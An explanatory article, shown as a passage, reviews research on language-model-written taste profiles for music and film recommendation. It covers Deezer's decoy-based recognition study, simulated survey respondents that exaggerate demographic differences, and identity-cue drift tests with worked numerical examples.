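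The Deezer team therefore added five decoy profiles, which are other people's profiles shown as a baseline. Each participant saw all 17 texts in random order and rated each from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). The score for a true profile is its rating minus the median of that person's five decoy ratings:

score = rating of the true profile − median rating of the decoys

The appendix does not give the decoy ratings of the participant above, so the ones below are invented.

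| Rater | Five decoy ratings | Median | Score for a true profile rated 4 | Score for a true profile rated 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Generous | 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

A 4 from the strict rater is a sign of recognition, but a 4 from the generous rater is no better than the rating a stranger's profile gets. The median also limits the effect of a decoy that fits by accident, like the one the strict rater gave a 5. The mean of that rater's five decoy ratings is 2.6, so using it instead would take a further 0.6 points off every true profile.

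Deezer drew the baseline's decoys from colleagues, who probably resemble each other more than Deezer's customers do. If a decoy describes taste similar to the listener's, the score understates how well the true profile fits. A decoy from someone of a different age or background may instead be too easy to reject, as in Spotify's test.

### The choice of model and the kind of listener

Participants rated their true profiles higher than the decoys. Llama's profiles had the highest average scores in all four time windows, although the margins of error overlapped. In an analysis of variance, the choice of model had a clear effect (p = 0.006, meaning that gaps this large would turn up about six times in a thousand if the models made no difference), but the time window did not (p = 0.19). A month of listening was about as good as a year, probably because the 15 tracks usually captured the main preferences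 either way.

Part of Llama's lead may come from its style. Its profiles were the longest, averaging about 638 characters against 543 for DeepSeek and 396 for Gemini, and they often named artists and tracks despite the instruction not to, which some participants liked. DeepSeek sometimes drew on labels such as "remastered" in track titles, which participants found less meaningful. The score cannot distinguish recognising the taste from liking the prose, because the researchers subtracted the same decoy median whichever model had written the true profile. Comparing each Llama profile only with Llama decoys would have solved this.

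It is also unclear which ratings the analysis included. The 768 ratings of true profiles, sorted into 12 groups, would give 756 degrees of freedom (the number of ratings minus the number of groups). The paper reports 1,076, which is the figure for all 1,088 ratings, including the decoys. If the analysis did include the decoys, the effect of the model may partly reflect how people rated profiles that each model wrote about somebody else.

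Specialists recognised themselves in their profiles more than generalists did. Deezer measures specialisation by how tightly a person's songs cluster in an embedding it computes from playlists and personal collections. The difference makes sense because 15 tracks can represent someone who plays little besides metal, but can only sample the taste of someone who moves between cumbia, house, chanson and jazz. Older participants and those who played older songs also gave their profiles higher scores. A preference for popular music made no clear difference.

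Women gave slightly lower scores than men, by 0.15 standard deviations for DeepSeek, 0.16 for Gemini and 0.07 for Llama. A gap of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. This is mildly reassuring, but the study had only 23 women and 40 men. With groups of that size, gaps like these often arise by chance, and the study could easily have missed a real gap two or three times larger. The ratings also cover only taste, so they do not show whether a profile implied the wrong age or gender.

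### Rap, metal and the doubly robust adjustment

Profiles built from more rap tracks received lower scores with all three models, and profiles with more music from the United States received higher ones. The models may describe rap badly, but Deezer's rap listeners could also be younger and have broader taste than the rest. Younger listeners and those with broader taste gave lower scores whatever the genre, so rap profiles could score lower even if the models described rap perfectly. Metal profiles could score higher even if the models described metal badly, because a devoted metal fan's taste is easy to summarise.

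Sguerra and colleagues tried to separate the genre from the listener with a doubly robust adjustment. For each genre, they divided the profiles into those with an above-median share of it and the rest. They then built two statistical models from facts about the listener and the profile: long-term genre habits, the genre mix of the 15 tracks, age and the specialist score. One model predicts the score that a profile would get with a high share of rap and with a low share. The other estimates the probability *p* that a profile with these characteristics falls into the high-rap group. For a high-rap profile, the estimated effect of rap is

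effect = [predicted score with high rap + (actual score − predicted score with high rap) / *p*] − predicted score with low rap

In an invented example, a profile with a high share of rap has an actual score of 1.8. The first model predicted 2.0 with high rap and 2.5 with low rap, and *p* is 0.5. The prediction for high rap was 0.2 too high, and dividing that error by 0.5 doubles it to 0.4, because only half of the comparable profiles are in the high-rap group and so each represents two. The effect is then (2.0 − 0.4) − 2.5 = −0.9, compared with −0.5 from the predictions alone. The researchers used the same formula with the groups swapped for low-rap profiles, averaged over all the profiles, and repeated the calculation 1,000 times on resampled data to get a margin of error.

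The method is called doubly robust because the average comes out right if either of the two models is correct. But it still assumes the researchers have measured every relevant factor, as Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026) note in *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*. If rap fans are fussier about how others describe their genre, for instance, nothing in Deezer's data would correct for that. If both models are wrong, the estimate can be further off than one from a simpler adjustment, according to *Misspecification of confounder-exposure and confounder-outcome associations leads to bias in effect estimates*.

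Deezer's version may have a more specific problem. The researchers hold the genre mix of the 15 tracks constant, among other things, but they also define the two groups by the share of rap in those same tracks. The paper does not say whether they left the genre under test out of the mix. If they kept it in, almost no high-rap profile would have a comparable low-rap one, and the result would depend heavily on the first model's guesses.

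After the adjustment, rap still lowered the scores with all three models and metal still raised them. Other effects depended on the model. Belgian music and world music lowered the scores of Llama's profiles but hardly affected those of Gemini and DeepSeek, while Canadian music raised the scores of Llama's and DeepSeek's profiles. The analysis covered up to 15 genres and countries for each model, so one or two of the effects could easily be due to chance. The results for rap and metal are more credible because they were consistent across models, but the three results are not independent, since the models described the same listeners and tracks.

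Even if the rap effect is real, poor metadata could explain it as well as poor writing by the models could. The catalogue gives each track one main genre. In the appendix example, it files a song by the Mexican duo Sin Bandera under rock, with Latin pop only as a secondary label, and DeepSeek listed rock among the participant's tastes. Four of the 15 tracks had no artist or genre. Rap may suffer more than metal from broad or missing labels. Sguerra and colleagues note that the models reacted differently to identical metadata, which suggests that the models matter for Belgian or Canadian music. That argument does not apply to rap, because all three models did worse on it. Researchers could test the metadata explanation by correcting the labels by hand for a few dozen listeners, generating the profiles again and checking whether the gap closes.

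The analysis also covers only genres that at least 20% of the participants (13 people) listened to. This leaves out the genres where one would most expect problems, such as reggae.

### Invented tracks and missing genres

In the comments, one participant who usually listens to a lot of reggae found no trace of it in any profile and suspected that the sampling period was too short. Another estimated that a fifth of the profiles included a genre they did not care about because they had often played a single track or artist, as apparently happened with one zouk track. The same person was sorry not to see carioca funk and Afrobeat, which they love but rarely stream because they do not know how to find good tracks. No summary of a listening history can fix that, since the history only contains what the person managed to find.

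Participants also complained about factual errors. One saw many track names that did not exist or were credited to the wrong artist, and noticed more of them in longer, more detailed descriptions. Another saw the electronic band WhoMadeWho described as rock, which skewed the rest of the description.

These comments make Llama's higher scores harder to interpret. Names make a profile easy to recognise, and one participant preferred the profiles that mentioned artists they knew, but each name could also be wrong. Gemini's short, general profiles avoid many such mistakes but may fit many of the company's employees. The three models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones probably invent fewer tracks, though nobody seems to have repeated the ratings with them.

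Podcast listeners in a Spotify study had similar complaints. In *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fabbri, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 47 people profiles written from 90 days of their listening. Most agreed their profile was a reasonable summary, but they disagreed on whether it captured their deeper interests. Some said it left out their favourite hosts, and several said recent listening had crowded out lasting tastes. A short window may therefore bother individual listeners, even though it made little difference to Deezer's averages.

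### Recognition and recommendation accuracy

Deezer also used the same profiles to recommend music. Sguerra and colleagues trained an encoder to place profiles and track descriptions in one space. For each participant, they mixed 1,000 tracks the person had not played with ten the person had played, none of which had been used to write the profile. They then counted how many of the ten ranked near the top.

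Higher recognition scores were weakly linked to slightly better recommendations for profiles written by Llama or Gemini, but not for those written by DeepSeek. Longer time windows improved recommendations for Gemini and DeepSeek but barely affected recognition. The test somewhat favoured longer windows, though, because the ten tracks came from the whole year. Listeners who liked popular tracks got better recommendations but did not recognise themselves in their profiles any more than others did.

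Gagliano, Homan and colleagues (2025) at Ithaca College also found that popularity matters for recommendation. In *Using Language Models for Music Recommendations with Natural-Language Profiles*, they had language models use written profiles to rank artists for 192 users of a site for discovering local music. The rankings were better for users whose favourite artists were more popular (a correlation of 0.34), while with matrix factorisation the correlation was practically zero. When the team used only each user's most popular artists, the written profiles did about as well as matrix factorisation, but with only the least popular ones they did clearly worse (0.74 against 0.81, where 0.5 is chance).

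The people who recognise themselves best in a profile may also not be the ones whose recommendations it improves most. Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation*, compared written profiles with a simple average of the embeddings of everything a person had watched, using 10,000 users of a streaming platform for films, television and sport. For people who later returned to something they had already watched, the written profile found 32% fewer of the right items in the top ten than the average did. For the 1,761 people whose later viewing was all new to them, it found about 10% more in the top 100, and the gain in the top ten was larger but too uncertain to rely on. This is probably because an average stays close to the titles a person watched, whereas a summary describes general themes, which help only when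 someone watches something new. Viewers who return to the same titles differ somewhat from Deezer's specialists, since a metal specialist may try a new band every week. Still, the comparison gives no reason to expect better recommendations from a profile that people recognise well.

Zhou and colleagues observe that the chief intended benefit of written profiles is still that users can read and check them. Users can say whether a profile sounds right, but according to Deezer's results, their judgement is a poor guide to how well the recommender will do with it. The participant in the appendix would presumably have kept Gemini's text and rejected DeepSeek's, but nothing in the study suggests that this choice would have made much difference to the music recommended. A worse problem is that people who do not recognise their profile may stop trusting a system that serves them well.

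Corrections to a profile can fail too. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) rebuilt the film recommender of Ramos and colleagues, changed a profile from a fan of romantic comedies to a fan of crime and mystery thrillers, and scored 330 titles before and after. Predicted ratings rose for every genre, by 0.086 stars for crime and 0.059 for romance, and the difference between those two increases was well within chance. The share of crime titles in the top 50 went from 28% to 30%. The system was using the profile mostly to judge how generously the person rated films. This conflicts with the earlier report by Ramos and colleagues that adding likings to a profile brought more matching items into the top ten. Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training, which taught the system to predict star ratings and not to rank films. That is plausible, but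 the ranking model that beat it in their tests does not read profiles, so they have not shown that a system that reads profiles would respond to edits if it were trained to rank.

Sguerra and colleagues suggest keeping two profiles, one for the user to read and another for the recommender. This would let each do its job well, but people would then be checking a text that does not decide what they hear, which removes most of the appeal of written profiles. A service that keeps two should at least apply corrections to the visible profile to the other one as well, and test that the recommendations change.

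### A small sample and no replication yet

The participants were Deezer employees aged 22 to 48 who volunteered and took part during paid working hours. They probably know more about genres than most customers, which could make them harsher judges of a vague profile or better at spotting a good one. They may also have rated profiles generously because they wanted their employer's research to succeed, although the comparison with decoys partly corrects for this. The 768 ratings of true profiles come from 64 people, and each genre effect may depend on only a dozen or so listeners. The finding that true profiles beat decoys probably holds, but a larger and more varied sample is needed to confirm the ranking of the models and the effects of particular genres.

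No direct replication appears to have been published by early December 2026, although the Deezer team released its code and ratings. Larger surveys have asked related questions without decoys. After their survey of interest labels, Wang and colleagues ran a second that compared model-written interests with topics from a conventional database. In that survey, 57% of respondents preferred the model's version and 20% rated the two as equal. This shows that the model's labels are better than the old ones, but people may prefer a label even if it would fit many others.

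At LinkedIn, 20 employees rated model-written summaries of themselves as job seekers. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports averages of 4.0 out of 5 for how well the summaries captured them and 4.05 for factual accuracy. In a separate example, the same system was given only a person's current role and education, and it described a senior educator at a secondary school as skilled in leadership, public speaking and Microsoft Office, none of which the input mentioned. Many people in that job would rate the description highly, even though the model had guessed it from their occupation.

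## Language models asked to guess tastes from demographics

When someone has little history, a model can fill the gaps in their taste profile with whatever it associates with their age, gender or race, and the profile can go wrong in the same way as LinkedIn's summary of the teacher. One way to check such guesses is to give a model only a person's demographic details, ask what that person likes, and compare the result with the person's own answers. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for music in *Tastes without distinction*, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to produce 554,940 simulated respondents to an American arts survey.

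### How the simulation worked

From 1982 to 2022, the US Survey of Public Participation in the Arts asked Americans which kinds of music they liked. The simulation is based on 9,249 people from the 2012 survey. For each one, the researchers wrote a prompt giving the person's age, sex, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education, household income, and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. A prompt might describe, for example, a 46-year-old White, non-Hispanic woman with a bachelor's degree and a household income of $67,500 who lives in a city. The model had to answer as that person, saying whether they liked each of 17 genres (yes or no), including opera, country, hip-hop and reggae. Each complete set of answers made up one simulated respondent. Social scientists call this method silicon sampling, and some market research companies have begun to offer panels built this way.

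The researchers repeated the whole survey 60 times, 30 with a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series and 15 each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Two people who share all seven facts get the same prompt, so a model's answers for them can differ only because of randomness in its output.

An earlier version of the paper was titled *Not-quite-human tastes*. Its abstract gives 277,470 simulated respondents for each company, or 30 for every real person, but its analysis uses 30 rounds from OpenAI and only 15 from each of the others. The August 2026 revision gives a total of 554,940, which equals 60 rounds of 9,249 people. The main findings are the same in both versions, and the genre figures below come from the earlier one.

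Ma, Zhang and colleagues compared the simulated and real answers on how many people liked each genre, how much each simulated list overlapped with the real person's, and which genres people tended to like together. They also measured how much taste varied with age, income, gender and race when the other facts were held equal.

### Wrong averages

The simulated respondents liked far too much music.

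| Share who like the genre | Real people | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic rock | 51% | 96% | 95% | 99% |
| Gospel | 26% | 86% | 89% | 76% |
| Folk | 19% | 82% | 61% | 45% |
| Hip-hop | 19% | 18% | 19% | 24% |
| Reggae | 16% | 7% | 14% | 11% |
| Average number of genres liked, out of 17 | 4.1 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 6.8 |

These totals imply a minimum error rate, because a simulated liking is correct only if the real person shares it, and the models simulated more gospel fans than there really were. Even if every real fan were among the simulated ones, about half of the likings from the OpenAI and DeepSeek models would be wrong, as would 42% of those from Anthropic's.

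Ma, Zhang and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them answer yes too often. A model writing a taste profile doesn't answer a list of yes-or-no questions, so it may not overstate what people like by this much. Tastes have also changed since 2012, but hardly enough to raise the share of people who like gospel from 26% to 86%.

All three models came within about five points of the real share of people who like hip-hop, but the averages for groups within that total were wrong. In the survey, white respondents were 11 percentage points less likely to like hip-hop than other respondents of the same age, sex, income, education and type of area. In the simulation, the gap was 43 points.

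The simulation also exaggerated gender differences. Women were 11 points more likely than comparable men to like Broadway musicals, and the simulation raised this gap to 56 points. For pop music, it raised the gap from 8 points to 41. Real women were also 5 points more likely than men to like country music, which does not fit the stereotype, and the simulation shrank that gap to about 1 point. Among real respondents, income had almost no connection with liking classical music or jazz, but richer simulated respondents were clearly more likely to enjoy both. Real white respondents were somewhat more likely to like pop, but simulated white respondents were less likely to.

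The researchers attribute this to internet text, which contains many claims about who likes what, such as that opera is for the elite, and much less about what ordinary people actually listen to. If so, a model writing a taste profile for a new listener, knowing only that she is a woman, will probably suggest musicals and pop rather than country.

People make similar mistakes. Among the German students whom Wühr and colleagues surveyed, the believed gender gap for romantic films was 2.74 standard deviations, while the actual gap was 1.20. The figures are not quite comparable, because the first also grows when raters agree with each other. Even so, language models probably learned some of their exaggeration from people.

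Across all 17 genres, the simulated lists fitted white, richer and better-educated respondents slightly worse than others, although the worst results might be expected for groups that appear least often in a model's training text. On the genres that reach the charts, the lists fitted white respondents better. Women's lists fitted worse than men's in both comparisons.

### Groups made too uniform

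A model can also make the members of a group too much alike. This error is separate from getting the group's average wrong, although the two often occur together. Real respondents were split almost evenly over classic rock, whereas nearly every simulated respondent liked it.

Newer models still have this problem. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporeans from 14 facts about each. Real people rated benefits fraud 2.51 on average, on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The simulated average was 1.00, so practically all the simulated people gave the lowest answer. The study excluded seven of the 27 questions from one analysis because the simulated answers to them did not vary. Overall, simulated answers matched the real person's only about 40% of the time.

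These questions are about values, and people may feel some pressure to condemn fraud, so the figures for taste could differ. But the pattern is consistent across subjects. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) reports that models gave less diverse answers than people did for every demographic group tested. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), training a model on an earlier round of the same survey helped it predict which questions divide people, but the model still underestimated how much they disagree.

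In taste profiles, lost variety also distorts the links between tastes. Ma, Zhang and colleagues measured these links with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association between liking two genres) to 1 (a perfect association). Across the 136 pairs of genres, the simulated values barely correlated with the real ones (0.06), although the two averages were close (0.247 and 0.264). The link between blues and classic rock fell from 0.40 in the real data to 0.04 in the simulation, because liking classic rock doesn't distinguish blues fans from others when almost everybody likes it.

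The association between hip-hop and bluegrass, measured by Cramér's V, rose from 0.07 to 0.61 in the simulation. Cramér's V has no sign, so the increase doesn't show whether simulated hip-hop fans tended to like bluegrass or dislike it. But the simulation made hip-hop's audience much less white and bluegrass's much more so, so liking one probably almost ruled out liking the other. Some real listeners enjoy both, and the simulated population would include almost none of them. The models had no information about anyone's tastes, so they might do better when a profile already lists a few of the person's favourites.

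Some researchers worry that models flatten the differences between groups, and others that models exaggerate them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, offer a measure that helps to sort this out. They calculate how much of the variation in people's answers comes from differences between groups:

η² = variation between groups / total variation

A value of 0 means that someone's group does not help predict their answer, and 1 means that it fully determines the answer. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, compared with about 67% in one model's answers. The measure rises when the gap between groups grows or when people within each group become more alike, and a model can exaggerate the gap and understate individual differences at the same time. More capable models did not do better, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually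 exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

### The right average and the wrong person

Suppose a film service has measured its users' tastes perfectly and found that 30% of women and 15% of men favour romances. Women are twice as likely as men to favour them, but assuming that any given woman does would still be wrong 70% of the time.

With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, a service that assumes romance for every woman and for no man is right about 300 of the women and 850 of the men, or 57.5% of everyone. If it assumed that nobody favours romances, it would be right about 700 women and 850 men, or 77.5%. Using a true fact about gender has made the service's beliefs less accurate. In terms of the measure above, gender explains very little:

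η² = 0.075² / (0.225 × 0.775) ≈ 0.03

Here 0.225 is the share of all users who favour romances, and each gender's share differs from it by 0.075. Gender accounts for about 3% of the variation in who favours romances, but the rule treats gender as if it explained all of it.

This error comes from turning a proportion into a statement about one person. Better data cannot remove it, because the averages in the example are already correct. Chen and colleagues' results show how little demographic facts reveal about an individual, even when the data are good. They built a lookup table that gives the most common real answer among people with the same demographics. On ten questions about American social attitudes, the table predicted individuals' answers correctly 59% of the time, and a statistical model trained on the same facts reached 62%. The best language model only matched the table. On questions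 about values from 63 countries, the language models scored 11 to 22 points below the table.

### When a weak guess beats no guess

A recommender can be useful without being right about most people, as long as it does better than the alternatives, which are poor for a new user. In the invented service, romance suits 30% of women and 22.5% of all users. If the service has one row of films to fill and is deciding whether to use romance, knowing that the user is a woman makes that row a third more likely to suit her. Many services would benefit from that improvement, so this is a fair reply to the base-rate argument.

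It holds only if no other choice does better. If 45% of the women favour comedies, the service should start with comedies. Comedy was the most popular of the 17 film genres among the students in Wühr and colleagues' study. Women and men liked it about equally, although people believed it was a female genre. A service that starts with something almost everyone likes may not need to know the user's gender.

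A language model's default choices may be a less reliable starting point for a new user. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to choose between pairs of films with no information about a user. All eight tended to favour films that critics admire over commercial hits. GPT-5.4 picked the critics' film 88% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it 78%, though the typical critics' film had about a twelfth as many IMDb ratings as the typical hit. Asking the models which film they would recommend to a general audience produced different rankings, so the starting point may depend on the wording of the prompt.

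The group figures also need to come from real users. Chen and colleagues found that models typically exaggerated the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the wrong group as the most extreme in half of the American comparisons. A service that takes its starting guess from a language model may therefore misjudge the size of a gap or even which group is the most extreme. When Chen and colleagues instead had models estimate what share of similar people would give each answer, the overall spread of answers came much closer to the real one than when the models answered as one person at a time, but their predictions about individuals were still no better than the lookup table's.

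Finally, a user's choices have to override the guess quickly. Suppose that someone who favours romances picks one 50% of the time, and anyone else picks one 10% of the time. Each romance a user picks then multiplies the odds that they favour the genre by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each other film multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. For a woman, the odds start at 0.3/0.7. The last column shows the results if the service starts from an exaggerated guess of 70%.

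| What the user has picked | Woman, starting at 30% | Man, starting at 15% | Woman, starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 15% | 70% |
| One romance | 68% | 47% | 92% |
| One film that is not a romance | 19% | 9% | 56% |
| Five films, none a romance | 2% | 1% | 11% |

With accurate figures, the estimates for a woman and a man with the same record differ by 15 points at first and by 1 point after five films that are not romances. With the exaggerated guess, a liking for romance is still the likelier conclusion after a first pick that suggests otherwise. The calculation also assumes that users choose freely. If the service fills a woman's first screen with romances, she will probably click on one, and the system will count the click as evidence for its guess.

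Unlike Grundy's records, a written taste profile usually has no confidence ratings that could fall in this way. A service could leave such guesses out of the profile and use them only to order the first few suggestions, or it could mark them as guesses and delete them once the person has made a handful of choices.

Asking people about their tastes is often easier than guessing from demographics. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reviews two consumer studies in which models could not reproduce how tastes differ between demographic groups. In one of them, simulated brand preferences matched real ones only when the prompt included facts about the individual. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes similar results for simulated people, whose accuracy differed less between groups when they were built from participants' own detailed accounts of themselves than when the prompts were based on demographics.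 A new user who names two favourite films probably tells the service more about their tastes than their age, gender and postcode would.

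## Film and music lists before and after an identity is added

If someone names a favourite director and then mentions that they are a woman, a Muslim or over fifty, a recommender's suggestions should not change much, because the director already gives some indication of their taste. Researchers check this with paired-prompt tests, in which they run the same request twice with one detail changed and compare the outputs. Identity cues do change the lists, on average towards films and songs that are popular with the group. But almost any rewording of a request also changes the list, and the early tests could not separate the two effects.

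### Fans of a director, with an identity attached

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?*, asked ChatGPT for 20 titles on behalf of imaginary fans. One version of the request began "I am a fan of" and a name, and the other added an identity before "fan", as in "I am a female fan of Michael Mann". The researchers used the names of 500 popular singers and of the 500 directors with the most popular films and series on IMDb. The identities covered age, gender, race, religion, country, continent, occupation and physique. The researchers turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words so that differences between two lists would come from the prompts.

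They compared the lists using three measures, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a model suggests these films to the fan of Mann and Wong Kar-wai, first without a cue and then with "female" added:

| Position | Without a cue | With "female" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Heat* | *Heat* |
| 2 | *Thief* | *Chungking Express* |
| 3 | *Drive* | *Thief* |
| 4 | *Chungking Express* | *Notting Hill* |
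| 5 | *Solaris* | *Amélie* |

Jaccard similarity is the number of shared titles divided by the number of distinct titles across both lists, which gives 3/7 = 0.43. SERP\* also depends on position. A shared title scores five points at the top of the second list, four in second place and so on, out of a possible 15, giving (5 + 4 + 3)/15 = 0.80. PRAG\* is the share of title pairs in the second list whose higher title also ranked above the other in the first list, with missing titles counted as last. Eight of the ten pairs qualify, so it is also 0.80. The exceptions are *Chungking Express* and *Thief*, which swapped places, and *Notting Hill* and *Amélie*, which are both new.

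Zhang and colleagues measured fairness by averaging the similarities for each group and subtracting the lowest average from the highest. They called the result SNSR. The reasoning is that if adding "American" barely changes a list and adding "African" changes it a lot, the list without a cue was already close to the one for Americans. African users who don't mention where they come from would then get suggestions meant for Americans.

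For films, the largest gaps in Jaccard similarity were for country (0.19) and race (0.17). For race, the closest group shared about 13 of its 20 films with the list made without an identity cue, and the furthest shared about 10. The gaps for music were much smaller, perhaps because a request from a fan of one singer mostly produces that singer's songs.

SNSR can miss large changes because it measures only the gap between groups in how far their lists move from the original. If adding "male" and adding "female" each replaced half of the list, SNSR would be zero even if the replacement films were different for each gender. ChatGPT's SNSR for gender was only 0.09 for films, although even the gender whose list stayed closer to the original had about six new titles out of 20.

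*Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems* (Sah, Lian and colleagues, February 2026) reports a larger version of the test. The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with 1,000 musical artists and 1,000 directors, half chosen for popularity and half by hand for diversity. Each list had 25 titles. All 32 of their SERP\* and PRAG\* gap figures for films are identical, to four decimal places, to those Zhang and colleagues published for ChatGPT and music. This is almost certainly a copying error, so only the Jaccard figures are usable.

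| Identity | ChatGPT, films | Gemini, films | ChatGPT, music | Gemini, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Continent | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Occupation | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Country | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Race | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Gender | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Age | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Physique | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

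The identities that matter most for films differ between the two models. Religion has by far the largest gap with Gemini but a modest one with ChatGPT, and the gaps for race and country are more than twice as large with ChatGPT. Some of this may come from the test, since the list lengths and directors differ. Still, a service could not use an audit of one model to decide which cues to worry about in another.

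### No viewing history and no control for wording

These tests give the model little information about the person. A fan of Michael Mann might like crime films, Los Angeles or Al Pacino. A model could reasonably use a group statistic as a weak starting guess, as a recommender might for a new user. The tests therefore cannot show whether a model would still rely on identity if it had the person's viewing history.

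Tests with imaginary fans also cannot show which of the two lists is better, because there is no viewing record to check them against. *CFaiRLLM* (Deldjoo and Di Noia, 2024) instead includes a person's film history in the prompt and checks both lists against films the person liked. In one of its illustrations, the prompt adds the cues "teen" and "female" for someone who enjoys comedies and action films from 1977 to 1998. The new list is similar enough to the old one to pass a similarity test, but it contains none of the films the person liked, while the old list contained two.

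The other weakness is that adding "female" changes the wording of the prompt as well as the information in it, and language models are sensitive to small changes in wording. Sah and colleagues review research in which slight changes to a prompt greatly altered the recommendations. This sensitivity makes one test used in both studies hard to interpret. The researchers misspelled "African" as "Afrian" and "Africcan" and found that the lists stayed further from the original than with misspellings of "American". They took this as evidence that the unfairness is robust. It may be, but an unfamiliar string of letters could also change the output by itself. They needed a paraphrase control, a reworded prompt with the same meaning, to measure how much the output changes from wording alone.

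### One sentence added to a fixed history

*Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (Gan and Dong, 2026) presents a method called PromptShift, which uses both a viewing history and paraphrase controls. It draws on two public datasets that record people's age and gender. MovieLens 1M contains about a million film ratings from 6,040 people, and Last.fm 1K contains about 19 million plays by nearly 1,000 listeners.

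The researchers sampled up to 600 people from each dataset and split each person's history by date. They drew the prompt from the earliest 72%, used the next 8% to adjust settings, and hid the last 20% for testing. Each prompt listed 25 items the person had liked, always in the same order, and asked for 30 new ones, of which the first 20 counted as the recommendation. A film counted as liked if the person gave it at least four stars, and a track if they had played it at least twice and more often than their typical track.

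For each person, the researchers compared several versions of the prompt:

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| History only | Nothing; this is the reference |
| Identity cue | One true sentence added, such as "The user's profile: gender is female" |
| Paraphrase controls | The instruction reworded in three ways, with no identity |

The cue gave the person's gender, age group (young adult, middle-aged or older) or both, with no description of what such people like and no instruction to take the cue into account. The paraphrases were equally plain. One, for example, was a request to "infer this viewer's movie preferences" from the history and recommend films to match. Gan and Dong ran all of these tests on GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights.

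### Drift and SliceShift on a five-film list

Drift measures how far a list has moved from the history-only list. It uses rank-biased overlap (RBO), which compares the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, and gives less weight to each further step:

RBO = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × Σ (*X*ₔ / *d*) *p*ᵈ + (*X*ₖ / *k*) *p*ᵏ

Drift = 1 − RBO

Here *X*ₔ is the number of titles that the two lists share in their top *d*, the sum runs from *d* = 1 to the list length *k*, and *p* is 0.9. The last term assumes that the lists would keep agreeing at the same rate if they were longer. Drift is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no titles in common.

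Treating the two invented lists above as a history-only list and a list with a cue gives:

| Depth *d* | Shared titles *X*ₔ | *X*ₔ / *d* | Weight *p*ᵈ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.810 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.729 | 0.486 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.656 | 0.492 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.590 | 0.354 |

The products add up to 2.637. Multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.293, and the last term adds 0.6 × 0.590 = 0.354. The RBO is therefore 0.647 and the Drift is 0.35.

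SliceShift measures whether the list has moved towards the tastes of the group in the cue, which Gan and Dong call a slice. They first calculate how popular each film is within the group, as the number of members who liked it divided by the number who liked the group's favourite film. They do the same for all users. The difference is the film's excess popularity:

excess(film, group) = popularity(film, group) − popularity(film, everyone)

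SliceShift = average excess of the list with the cue − average excess of the history-only list

These invented popularity figures show how it works:

| Film | Popularity among women | Popularity among everyone | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heat* | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| *Thief* | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| *Drive* | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| *Collateral* | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| *Chungking Express* | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
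| *Solaris* | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| *Stalker* | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| *Amélie* | 0.65 | 0.50 | +0.15 |
| *Notting Hill* | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |

The average excess is −0.04 for the history-only list and +0.04 for the list with the cue, so SliceShift is 0.08. Suppose a paraphrase had instead produced *Heat*, *Chungking Express*, *Thief*, *Collateral* and *Stalker*. The first three titles match the list with the cue and the last two are again new, so Drift is also 0.35. But the average excess is still −0.04, so SliceShift is zero. Only the list with the cue moved towards films that women like more than other people do.

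### Most of the change came from wording

The cue changed the lists more than the paraphrases did for all three models and both datasets, and SliceShift was always positive.

| Dataset and model | Drift from paraphrase | Drift from cue | Difference | SliceShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.495 | 0.571 | 0.076 | 0.060 |
| MovieLens, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.464 | 0.526 | 0.062 | 0.055 |
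| MovieLens, Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.522 | 0.070 | 0.058 |
| Last.fm, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.611 | 0.638 | 0.027 | 0.068 |
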